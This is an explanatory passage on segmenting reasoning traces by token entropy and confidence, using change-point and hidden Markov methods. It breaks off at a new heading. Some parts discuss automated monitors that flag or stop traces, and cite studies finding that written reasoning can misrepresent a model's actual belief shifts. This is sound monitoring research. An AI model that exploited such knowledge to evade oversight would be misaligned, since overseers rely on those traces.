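# Segmenting model reasoning into phases using confidence time series

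## What is a confidence time series, and what is a reasoning phase?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers train models this way because the extra writing raises accuracy on hard problems. Engineers who want to stop a model once it has its answer also inspect the trace, as do safety researchers looking for flawed logic or bad intentions. A person or a second language model can read the trace, but segmentation by confidence doesn't require reading it. At every word, the model produces probabilities for what comes next, and these show how sure it is. Taken in order, they form a confidence time series, which statistical methods can divide into stretches, as they do with heart recordings or price histories.

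### From a trace to a series of numbers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and make up the next-token distribution. The model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual output format, in which one special token opens the thinking, another closes it, and the answer follows. The trace is the text between those two tokens.

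Wang and colleagues put reasoning traces at more than 5,000 tokens, compared with a few hundred when an ordinary model is prompted to think step by step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) collected twenty traces from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems, and the traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The example below is invented and much shorter than a real trace. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5.

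1. I'll count the multiples of 3, count the multiples of 5, and add the two counts.
2. 100 / 3 is 33.3, so there are 33 multiples of 3.
3. 100 / 5 is 20, so there are 20 multiples of 5, and 33 + 20 = 53.
4. Let me test the method on 1 to 15: it gives 5 + 3 = 8, but the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which makes 7.
5. Wait, I counted 15 twice, so plain adding is wrong and I should subtract the multiples of 15.
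6. There are 6 of those up to 100, and 53 − 6 = 47.
7. On 1 to 15 the new method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, which matches the list.

The model then answers 47, correctly. Call this the counting trace.

A confidence time series is a sequence of numbers, one for each position in a trace, computed by summarising the next-token distribution in the same way each time. A trace of 4,208 tokens becomes 4,208 numbers in order, with none of the words kept. "Time" here means position in the text. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, analyses the series with tools used for audio and radio signals, such as filters and spectra.

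### Three ways to score one position

Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Then

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens are equally likely, so higher entropy means more uncertainty about the next token.

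Token confidence comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, whose method, DeepConf, uses it to pick the better traces out of many for the same problem. It looks only at the $k$ likeliest tokens, with probabilities $p_t^{(1)}$ to $p_t^{(k)}$:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)}.$$

A high confidence value means the model is sure, even though small probabilities raise the value. Mallappa explains that when the top candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have only tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are very negative.

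The surprisal of the token $x_t$ that the model sampled is $s_t = -\ln p_t(x_t)$. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model could have sampled. Surprisal is noisier than entropy because it depends on which token the model happened to sample.

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, and take $k = 4$.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Token entropy | Token confidence | Surprisal if the model draws a likeliest token |
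|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 3.46 | 0.03 |
| Flat: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Two-way: 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 3.80 | 0.70 |

For the peaked distribution, $-\ln 0.97$ is 0.030 and $-\ln 0.01$ is 4.605. Entropy is therefore 0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.17, and confidence is (0.030 + 3 × 4.605) / 4 = 3.46. Surprisal is 0.03 in 97% of draws and 4.61 in the other 3%, when the model samples one of the three unlikely tokens. For the flat distribution, every token has $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$, so all three measures equal 1.39.

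Entropy and confidence both rank the peaked distribution as surer than the flat one, but they rank the peaked and two-way distributions in opposite orders. The two-way distribution is split almost evenly between two words, and its entropy is four times that of the peaked one. Yet its token confidence is 3.80, higher than the 3.46 of the peaked distribution, where the model was 97% sure. Entropy weights each logarithm by the token's own probability, so very unlikely candidates hardly count. Confidence weights all $k$ candidates equally, so the two very unlikely ones here dominate the average. When the $k$ tokens hold all the probability and $u$ is the flat distribution over them, entropy equals $\ln k - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ and confidence equals $\ln k + \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value can change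 when the two are swapped. Segmenting the same trace by entropy and by confidence can therefore give different results for where the model hesitated, even if neither segmentation contains an error.

Real vocabularies are much larger, and the software that runs a model often returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes entropy from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Mallappa likewise sets $k$ to 20 for token confidence.

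The raw series is jagged, so most researchers smooth it, and the amount of smoothing affects what they can detect. Fu and colleagues average token confidence over sliding windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens. Sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces average about 29 tokens, so one such window would cover about 70 of them. That may be suitable for ranking whole traces, but it would average out a check that lasts three sentences. A common compromise is to average within each paragraph. *ETR* (2026), which trained models to reason more briefly, rewarded falling entropy and reached 68.04% accuracy with paragraph averages, compared with 56.31% with single tokens. *ETR* explains the difference by arguing that swings from token to token mostly reflect word choice and are a poor measure of logical doubt. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it directly.

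Even a smooth curve needs interpretation. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that high entropy can accompany either a useful search among alternatives or confusion, and that low entropy can accompany either a sound conclusion or a premature one. In the counting trace, entropy would probably be very low when the model writes "53".

### Uncertainty about the next word, uncertainty about the answer

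Entropy, confidence and surprisal at a position inside the trace all concern the next token, not how sure the model is of its final result. These two kinds of uncertainty can vary independently. After "100 / 3 is" in sentence 2, the next token is nearly determined, so token entropy is close to zero, although the model has not yet worked out any total. At the start of sentence 7, the model has reached 47 and is unlikely to change its answer, but token entropy is high because the sentence could begin in many ways.

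Answer entropy captures the uncertainty about the result, and getting it requires an interruption. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, stop after each reasoning step and append a prompt such as "The answer is". The model writes an answer on the spot. They then compute the token entropy at each of the answer's $m$ tokens and take the mean:

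$$A_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H_{i,j},$$

where $H_{i,j}$ is the entropy at the $j$-th token of the answer forced after step $i$. The series now has one value per step. On the counting trace one would expect it to be low after sentence 3, when the forced answer is 53, to rise at sentence 5, and to fall again once the model has 47.

Averaging entropy over the answer's tokens can understate the model's uncertainty. For example, if the model gives 53 and 47 equal probability and writes each digit as one token, the first digit has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the second has almost none. The mean is 0.35, half the true uncertainty about the answer. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by forcing an answer 100 times at every sentence and measuring the spread of the answers, but this takes much more compute. Wang and colleagues append only the marker that ends the thinking and measure the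 entropy of the next token, which takes about as much compute as generating one extra token. They report that this value falls and levels off as the model's accuracy levels off, whereas entropy inside the trace is much noisier and has no clear relation to accuracy.

So a result about answer entropy does not carry over to token entropy. Published work often calls both of them simply "entropy".

### Four kinds of work

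A phase is a stretch of a trace in which the model does one kind of work. Planning states what to do, as in sentence 1 of the counting trace. Computing carries it out, as in sentences 2, 3 and 6. Checking tests a result or method already in hand, as in sentences 4 and 7. Backtracking gives up one line of work for another, as in sentence 5. The seven sentences make six phases because sentences 2 and 3 form a single computing phase.

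*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which has a language model classify reasoning steps, defines several of the borders between phases. A step counts as backtracking only if it reverses course, not if it merely moves on to the next computation. Verification covers only the act of checking. Announcing a sub-problem as a milestone differs from just computing an intermediate value. Even with these rules, sentence 5 could fit two phases, because it abandons the old method and plans the new one. The definition of backtracking in *Apriel-Reasoner* includes the pivot to an alternative, so the whole sentence counts as backtracking. Another scheme could split it, and researchers do use different schemes.

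A phase depends on what the text does, while a segment is a stretch of the series that a statistical method treats as one piece. A method might cut the counting trace into four segments or fifteen, but you couldn't tell from the confidence values alone that one of them was "checking".

### Why leave the text unread?

The plainest reason to use token entropy is that it requires no extra computation during inference, as *ERR+* (2026) notes, because the model already computes its next-token distribution. Mallappa recorded the 20 most likely tokens at every position while a small model generated 22 million tokens, which took 84 minutes on a single graphics card. A second language model that reads every trace has to process all that text again. Answer entropy does require extra computation, because measuring it involves interrupting the model.

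The method can also segment the series without anyone labeling thousands of sentences as planning or checking, although evaluating the results requires such labels.

Wording can also mislead. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "Wait" through the training histories of open models and found that it comes mostly from training data, though many people treat it as a sign that a model is rethinking its work. In 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that did not use the word, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens in 17 of them. Of 14 models that started from such bases and were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 picked up the word. The other hardly used it and opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. A program that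 looks for "Wait" would find almost no backtracking in that model, however often it backtracked.

Whole sentences can mislead too. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in individual steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. In Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, over 30% of the steps on mathematics problems had almost no effect. Some of the steps without effect in their tests were self-checks. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared a language model that read the trace with classifiers trained on the reasoning model's internal activations. On easier, recall-based questions, the classifiers could predict the final answer far earlier than the language model could. The gap was small for DeepSeek-R1 on hard science questions. The text was still partly informative, since backtracking and sudden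 realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the classifiers detected a large shift in the model's belief. Results were inconsistent on whether, within a response, the shift came at the same step as the words.

The confidence series may have these problems too. A segmentation method ignores the words, but the probabilities it uses are predictions of those words. Mallappa found that token confidence drops sharply at words like "Wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens. If a model writes "Wait" out of habit, that habit may also affect the series.

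Outsiders work mostly with models whose weights they can download, because OpenAI withholds data they would need from its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that covers GPT-5.5, says the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens and offers summaries instead. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, listed token log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in its 2025 documentation, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect. Wang and colleagues found a partial workaround for cases where the reasoning text is visible. They ran a small local model over Claude 3.7's reasoning and used the small model's entropy, which measures its own uncertainty rather than Claude's, to decide when Claude could stop.

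Two separate questions remain. One is whether the segments match the phases, and the other is whether a monitor, an automated system that watches a trace and flags, stops or scores it, can rely on the segments. In the counting trace, the model settles on 53 after sentence 3 and on 47 after sentence 6. A method could detect both moments from answer entropy and still miss that sentence 4 is a check. A monitor that stopped the model after sentence 3 would have returned 53 instead of the later answer, 47.

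## How do change-point and hidden-state methods divide a series?

Change-point methods estimate where the behaviour of a series shifts. Hidden-state methods assume that the series switches among a few states, possibly returning to earlier ones, and estimate which state it was in at each position. Some of these methods work while the model is still writing, while others need the finished trace. A monitor that stops the model early has to use the first kind.

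The examples below use one invented series of seven entropy values, in nats: 1.1, 0.9, 0.5, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The series starts near 1, dips briefly at step 3, and stays near 0.2 from step 5 on.

### CUSUM: adding up evidence for a change

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It watches for a change from one known distribution, $f_0$, to another, $f_1$. Suppose entropy follows a normal distribution with mean 1.0 before the change and mean 0.2 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both cases. Each new value $x$ gets a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when $x$ is more probable under $f_1$ than under $f_0$:

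$$Z = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \frac{(x-1.0)^2-(x-0.2)^2}{2\times 0.4^2} = 3-5x.$$

A value of 0.6, halfway between the means, gives $Z = 0$ and favours neither side. CUSUM adds up the ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_0 = 0,\qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}+Z_t).$$

It raises an alarm the first time $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
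| Entropy $x$ | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ratio $Z$ | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Sum $S$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

With $h = 5$, the alarm comes at step 7. The dip at step 3 raises the sum to 0.5, but the next value returns it to zero, so the dip doesn't affect later sums. The floor at zero also keeps the earlier high values from delaying the alarm. Without it, the total would be −5.5 after step 4 and only 0.5 by step 7.

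The sum also estimates when the change happened. It was last at zero at step 4, so the estimated start of the new regime is step 5. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that this is the maximum likelihood estimate of the change point.

A simpler detector would fire whenever any single entropy value fell below, say, 0.4. It would have detected this change at step 5, two steps before CUSUM. But about 7% of values from the "before" distribution also fall below 0.4, so it would raise a false alarm every 15 steps on average.

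### What the threshold guarantees

Both of CUSUM's main guarantees depend on how fast the sum tends to move. After the change, the average value of $Z$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(f_1\,\|\,f_0)=\int f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(f_1\,\|\,f_0)$ measures how much evidence one observation supplies, on average, that the change has happened. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the example it is 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2 nats per step. Before the change, the average $Z$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(f_0\,\|\,f_1)$, which here is 3 − 5 × 1.0 = −2. The sum therefore tends to stay near zero until the change and then climb by about 2 per step. The two divergences are equal only because the two normal distributions have the same spread. Xu and colleagues, who run CUSUM on answer entropy, measured $\mathrm{KL}(f_1\,\|\,f_0)$ between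 0.87 and 1.31 nats in three models.

The first guarantee limits false alarms. If no change ever happens, CUSUM takes at least $e^h$ steps on average to raise an alarm. Under $f_0$, the likelihood ratio $f_1/f_0$ averages exactly 1, so when the sum starts from zero, the running product of these ratios has a probability of at most $e^{-h}$ of ever reaching $e^h$. Each return of the sum to zero starts a new attempt with the same bound. An alarm therefore takes at least $e^h$ attempts on average, and every attempt lasts at least one step. With $h = 5$, that means at least 148 steps.

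The second guarantee concerns the delay. An engineer who wants false alarms to be at least $\gamma$ steps apart on average can set $h = \ln\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the expected delay after a real change approaches

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}.$$

For $h = 5$ and a divergence of 2, the delay is 2.5 steps. The alarm in the example came on the third value after the drop. Because the formula contains a logarithm, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay when the two distributions are far apart. At a divergence of 2, making them ten times rarer adds 2.3 / 2 = 1.15 steps. Halving the divergence doubles the delay.

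No other detector does much better under the same conditions. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first result of this kind, in 1971. It also describes how he analysed CUSUM as a collection of one-sided tests, the same idea as the repeated attempts above. Lorden judged a detector by its delay under the worst possible change point and the worst possible run of earlier values. He proved that CUSUM's delay approaches the minimum as the false-alarm requirement gets stricter. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts George Moustakides's later proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

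Small shifts are harder to detect. Xie and colleagues simulate a series with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 steps later. A threshold of 1 would speed up detection, but it produces a false alarm at step 112 of the same series.

All of this assumes the engineer knows $f_0$ and $f_1$. When $f_1$ is unknown, a generalised version of CUSUM tries every candidate $f_1$ and keeps the one that fits best. Xie and colleagues note that this version usually lacks CUSUM's simple step-by-step update, so practitioners limit it to a window of recent values.

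### Cutting a finished series into segments

CUSUM needed steps 6 and 7 before it could be confident about step 5. A method that works on a finished trace can use the values on both sides of every possible cut, and it can place many cuts at once. The usual approach gives each segment a cost for how badly it fits the data and adds a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each change point. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, write the total as

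$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \mathcal{C}(\text{segment } i) + \beta m,$$

where $m$ is the number of change points. A common cost is twice the negative log-likelihood of the segment. For normal data with a standard deviation of 0.4, and leaving out a constant, this equals the squared distances from the segment's own mean, added up and divided by 0.16.

For the seven values, a single segment has a cost of 6.30. One cut after step 4 reduces the cost to 1.42, plus one penalty. Giving the dip its own segment takes three cuts and reduces the cost to 0.25, plus three penalties. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for penalising complexity, sets $\beta$ to the logarithm of the series length for each extra parameter. Each new segment here adds one parameter, its mean, so $\beta = \ln 7 = 1.95$. The totals are then 6.30, 3.37 and 6.09, so the single cut has the lowest total.

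The number of segments depends on the penalty $\beta$. Below 0.59 the dip becomes a separate segment, and above 4.88 the method finds no change. So a claim that a trace has twelve segments means little without the penalty used. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension that computes the best segmentations for a range of penalties, which at least shows which cuts remain as the penalty changes.

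Finding the best segmentation by trying them all is impossible for a long trace, but the problem breaks into smaller ones. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest total for the first $s$ values. If the last cut comes after position $t$, everything before it must already be in its best segmentation, so

$$F(s)=\min_{t<s}\bigl\{F(t)+\mathcal{C}(y_{t+1},\dots,y_s)+\beta\bigr\}.$$

A program works from left to right, comparing every $s$ with every earlier $t$. A trace of 4,208 tokens requires about 8.9 million comparisons, and the number grows with the square of the trace's length.

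Killick and colleagues' PELT method skips comparisons that can't affect the result. If putting the last cut at $t$ is already so much worse than putting it at $s$ that it can't win whatever comes next, PELT drops $t$ for good, and it still finds the exact minimum. Computing time grows linearly with the series length if change points keep appearing as the series gets longer; otherwise, the worst case is still quadratic. Binary segmentation, a popular older method, finds the best single cut, then the best cut within each half, and so on. It is faster in practice but can miss the minimum, and Killick and colleagues found PELT's segmentations substantially more accurate.

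### Putting probabilities on the cuts

PELT returns one segmentation and no measure of how close the alternatives were. Bayesian change-point detection returns probabilities. The version by Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, works on a live series and tracks the run length, meaning the time since the last change. At each step the run either grows by one or drops to zero. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length $r_t$ and updates them all when a new value arrives:

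$$P(r_t,x_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_t\mid r_{t-1})\;P(x_t\mid r_{t-1},\,\text{values in that run})\;P(r_{t-1},x_{1:t-1}).$$

The first factor is the prior chance that a run continues or ends, and the second is how well the values already in the run predict the new one. On the example series, the dip at step 3 would shift some probability towards a run that had just started. The 1.0 at step 4 fits the old run better, so most of that probability would move back. From step 5 onwards, each low value would add support for a new run.

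This method requires a prior for what segments look like and how long they last, but unlike CUSUM, it doesn't require the distribution after the change to be specified. Adams and MacKay usually use a constant chance of a change at each step. For 4,050 magnetic measurements from a borehole, they set it to one in 250, and the drops in run length matched the visible jumps in the data. Storing every possible run length takes more memory as the series grows, so they suggest discarding those with negligible probability.

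Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues applied an offline Bayesian method to text from GPT-3.5. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), they resampled the rest of the text from each token, recorded the distribution of final answers, and measured how far it had moved from the distribution at the start. Their change-point model estimates how many changes this series contains and where they are. They accept a change when the data favour at least one change over none by a factor of more than nine. In one question about an actress, the answers stayed mostly correct until the 34th token, then shifted abruptly to a wrong name. Their series tracks the final answer, so it is closer to answer entropy than to token entropy.

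### Hidden Markov models: segments that can recur

To PELT, the first and last segments of a trace are unrelated even if they look identical. That is awkward for reasoning, where a model may compute, check and then compute again. A hidden Markov model lets the series return to an earlier condition. It assumes a small number of unobserved states and has two sets of probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each state to each other state at the next step. Emission distributions give the values that each state tends to produce. Write $a(i,j)$ for the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $g_i(x)$ for how probable the value $x$ is in state $i$. A path of states $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and the values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ then have the joint probability

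$$P(z_1)\,g_{z_1}(x_1)\;\prod_{t=2}^{n} a(z_{t-1},z_t)\,g_{z_t}(x_t).$$

Each state depends only on the one before it, and each value depends only on the current state.

In this example, the two states have the same distributions as before. State 1 has mean 1.0, state 2 has mean 0.2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.4. The series is equally likely to begin in either state. At every step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Each switch therefore lowers a path's log-probability by $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9 = 2.20$ compared with staying. Assigning a value $x$ to state 2 instead of state 1 changes the log-probability by $Z = 3 - 5x$, the same log-likelihood ratio that CUSUM uses.

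Moving to state 2 for step 3 alone takes two switches. The total penalty is $2\ln 9 = 4.39$ and the gain is only 0.5, so the most probable path stays in state 1 through the dip. Moving to state 2 at step 5 and staying there takes one switch. The penalty is 2.20 and the gain over the last three steps is 1.5 + 2.0 + 2.5 = 6.0, so the most probable path includes this switch.

Entropy can't go below zero, so a single value can contribute at most 3.0, which is too little for this model to assign a one-step dip its own state. At a typical low value of 0.2, each step gains 2.0, so a dip has to last three steps to outweigh the penalty for switching states and back. The model could miss a short check inside a long computation for the same reason, even if the check's entropy differed clearly from that of the surrounding steps.

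The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path without testing all of them. At each step it keeps only the most probable path ending in each state, because a less probable path to the same state would remain less probable however the two continued. Here, with two states and seven steps, it keeps two paths at a time out of 128 possible ones. At the end it picks the more probable of the two and traces it back to the first step.

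The forward–backward algorithm shows the uncertainty that a single best path leaves out, by combining all paths into a probability for each state at each step. In the example, it gives state 2 a probability of 20% at step 3, 84% at step 5 and 98% at step 7. Most of the 20% comes from paths that switch to state 2 early and stay there through the high value at step 4. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes that the run-length method's update is essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, with run lengths in place of states.

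In practice nobody knows the means or the switching probabilities beforehand. Expectation-maximisation estimates them by alternating two steps from an initial guess:

1. With the current parameters, compute the probability of each state at each position and of each switch between neighbouring positions.
2. Re-estimate the parameters with these probabilities as weights. A state's new mean, for example, is the average of all the values, each weighted by the probability that the state produced it.

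Each round of fitting makes the data at least as probable under the model as before, and the procedure stops when the improvement is negligible. It can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. *Unsupervised Neural Hidden Markov Models* (Tran, Bisk and colleagues, 2016) describes this as likely. Two people who fit the same traces from different starting points can therefore end up with different states, so researchers repeat the fit from many starting points.

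### How long a state lasts

A constant switching probability also means that dwell times, the number of steps the series spends in a state before leaving, follow a geometric distribution. With a 0.9 chance of staying at each step, the probability of a dwell time of exactly $k$ steps is $0.1 \times 0.9^{k-1}$. The mean dwell time is ten steps, but the most likely is one step.

A hidden Markov model describes phase lengths poorly when they are measured in tokens. Suppose phases last 29 tokens on average, about one sentence in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected. Under the model, the most likely length is then one token, and 16% of phases end within five tokens, which few people would consider long enough to count as a stretch of planning.

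A hidden semi-Markov model gives each state its own distribution of durations. When the series enters a state, the model draws a duration, keeps the state for that long, and then moves to a different one. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) compares three choices for this distribution. A shifted Poisson distribution needs one parameter per state, and a shifted negative binomial needs two. Estimating a separate probability for every possible duration is the most flexible choice, but it would need 796 parameters for four states with durations of up to 200 tokens. The end of the series may cut the last segment short, so the correct calculation for that segment uses the probability that the state lasts at least that long.

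Pohle, Adam and Beumer (2021), in *Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models*, estimate the probability of each dwell time separately but penalise jagged distributions. They split each state into a chain of sub-states that the series must pass through in order, which turns the problem back into an ordinary hidden Markov model. This needs a lot of computation when durations are long. Four states with 200 sub-states each make 800, and the standard algorithm's work per step grows with the square of that number. If confidence were averaged to one value per sentence, the same phases would last only a few steps, which would avoid most of this computation.

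### States with their own dynamics

Each state described so far has a fixed level, with values scattered around it. But token confidence sometimes follows a curve, as in the 50-token recovery after words like "Wait". A hidden Markov model with such states would have to approximate the recovery using several states at successive levels.

In a switching linear dynamical system, each state has a rule for how things move. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, give the general form:

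$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{state } k \text{ follows state } j) &= a(j,k),\\
x_t &= A_k\,x_{t-1}+b_k+v_t,\\
y_t &= C_k\,x_t+d_k+w_t.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $k$ is the state at step $t$, which switches as in a hidden Markov model. Each state has its own matrix $A_k$ and offset $b_k$, which move a hidden vector from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$. The observed values $y_t$ are a linear function of that vector plus noise, and $v_t$ and $w_t$ are the random noise terms. If $x_t$ is a single number and $A_k = 0.95$, each step closes 5% of the remaining gap to a resting level. After 50 steps, 92% of the original gap has closed, so one state can describe the whole recovery. The method also suits data with many dimensions, such as a model's internal activations.

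The standard system still has geometric dwell times, and its switching probabilities don't depend on $x_t$. Linderman and colleagues added that dependence and tested it on 10,000 simulated steps of a point circling an oval track, with four states for the different parts of the track. Their version recovered the four states and could generate new laps. Data generated by the standard version didn't resemble laps, because the switches came at random places. If a model starts checking when its confidence gets low enough, a standard system can't represent that trigger.

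### Where reasoning traces strain the assumptions

CUSUM's guarantees, and the usual forms of the other methods, assume that the noise at each position is independent of the noise at neighbouring positions. Confidence values violate this assumption because consecutive tokens share almost all their context. Smoothing makes the dependence much stronger, because two adjacent averages over 2,048 tokens have 2,047 tokens in common. In the CUSUM example, one stray value of 0.3 before the change adds 1.5 to the sum, which is too little to set off the alarm. If smoothing spread that value over four positions, it would add 6.0 and set off the alarm.

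Romano and Rigaill (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, warn that standard detectors can greatly overestimate the number of changes in such data. Their method models the dependence explicitly. CUSUM has a similar extension, which compares each new value with a prediction based on earlier values. Xie and colleagues explain that this extension keeps the false-alarm guarantee and the optimal delay under suitable conditions, but the user has to supply the predictions. Xu and colleagues keep the simple version and cite a theorem that CUSUM-type detectors remain consistent under fairly mild dependence. Consistency, which means that the detector locates a shift correctly given enough data, is a weaker property than the $e^h$ bound, which their argument doesn't restore.

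Dependence also distorts the number of states chosen for a hidden Markov model. Researchers usually choose this number by fitting several models and comparing them with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) tested three criteria, AIC, BIC and ICL, on simulated data that always came from two states. They broke one assumption at a time and simulated 100 data sets of 5,000 values in each case. AIC and BIC are the most popular criteria, while ICL also favours states whose values overlap little.

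| Feature of the simulated data | AIC chose two states | BIC chose two states | ICL chose two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% of values are outliers | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Dwell times are not geometric | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Values are correlated within a state | 0% | 5% | 100% |

When values within each of the two simulated states were correlated, BIC chose three states in 95% of runs, and AIC always chose four or five. The extra states absorbed structure that the model could not otherwise represent. Confidence series probably have all three problems in the table, so a fitted model with five states is weak evidence for five kinds of reasoning. ICL seems to avoid the extra states in this simulation, where the two states were easy to tell apart. According to the 2017 study, it can fail when real states produce similar values, as computing and checking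 arithmetic might.

Some methods infer the number of hidden states from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (Johnson and Willsky, 2012) does this and also explicitly models how long each state lasts. Structure that the model doesn't capture can still show up as extra states.

An engineer typically estimates $f_0$ and $f_1$ on a sample of traces and applies them to new problems, so the distributions also have to stay the same from one trace to the next. If entropy on an easy problem averages 0.5 from the start, CUSUM with the settings above climbs by 3 − 5 × 0.5 = 0.5 per step and raises an alarm after about ten steps, although nothing has changed. On a hard problem where entropy falls only to 0.6, the average $Z$ after the change is zero, and the alarm may come very late. Even within one trace, the average may drift slowly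 as the text grows, and a method that fits flat segments will split this gradual change into several segments.

These weaknesses vary by method, and so do the results. Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, argue that no single detector is best for every kind of series. They run ten detectors and accept a change point when enough of them, for instance five, place it at roughly the same point. This protects against errors specific to one algorithm, but agreement is weaker evidence when all ten share an assumption that the data violate.

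### Why the output has numbers and no names

Even a perfect fit would not show which state is planning. In the two-state example, swapping the labels 1 and 2 everywhere, along with their means and switching probabilities, leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so no amount of data can favour one labelling. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under general conditions, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines all the parameters of a hidden Markov model except for this relabelling. In switching linear dynamical systems, rotating the hidden vector and adjusting the matrices to match also leaves the observations unchanged. Linderman and colleagues therefore recovered a rotated version of the true path on the oval track.

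People name the states after the model has been fitted. Pohle and colleagues (2021) fitted three states to the hourly positions of a muskox in Greenland and interpreted them as roughly resting, foraging and relocating. One state had short steps and another had long ones, and the researchers could interpret them because they already knew how muskoxen behave and what the step lengths meant. Low entropy is harder to interpret. In the counting trace, next-token entropy would probably be low both when the model computes 33 + 20 = 53 and when it works out 5 + 3 = 8 during a check, so one state could easily cover both.

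Naming the states can also make them seem to match known categories better than they do. Tran and colleagues fitted an ordinary hidden Markov model with 45 states to English text and compared the states with parts of speech. When several states could share one part of speech, 62.5% of words got the right one. When each part of speech could belong to only one state, the figure for the same fitted states fell to 41.4%.

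## What makes token entropy rise and fall?

Models write most of a reasoning trace with almost no uncertainty about the next token. The average entropy of a passage therefore depends on a minority of uncertain positions, and at many of these the model is choosing a linking word such as "wait" or "thus". If the model uses such words more often, token entropy rises, even if the model hasn't moved from computing to checking. Entropy also changes with the sampling temperature and with which model computes the probabilities.

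### Forking tokens

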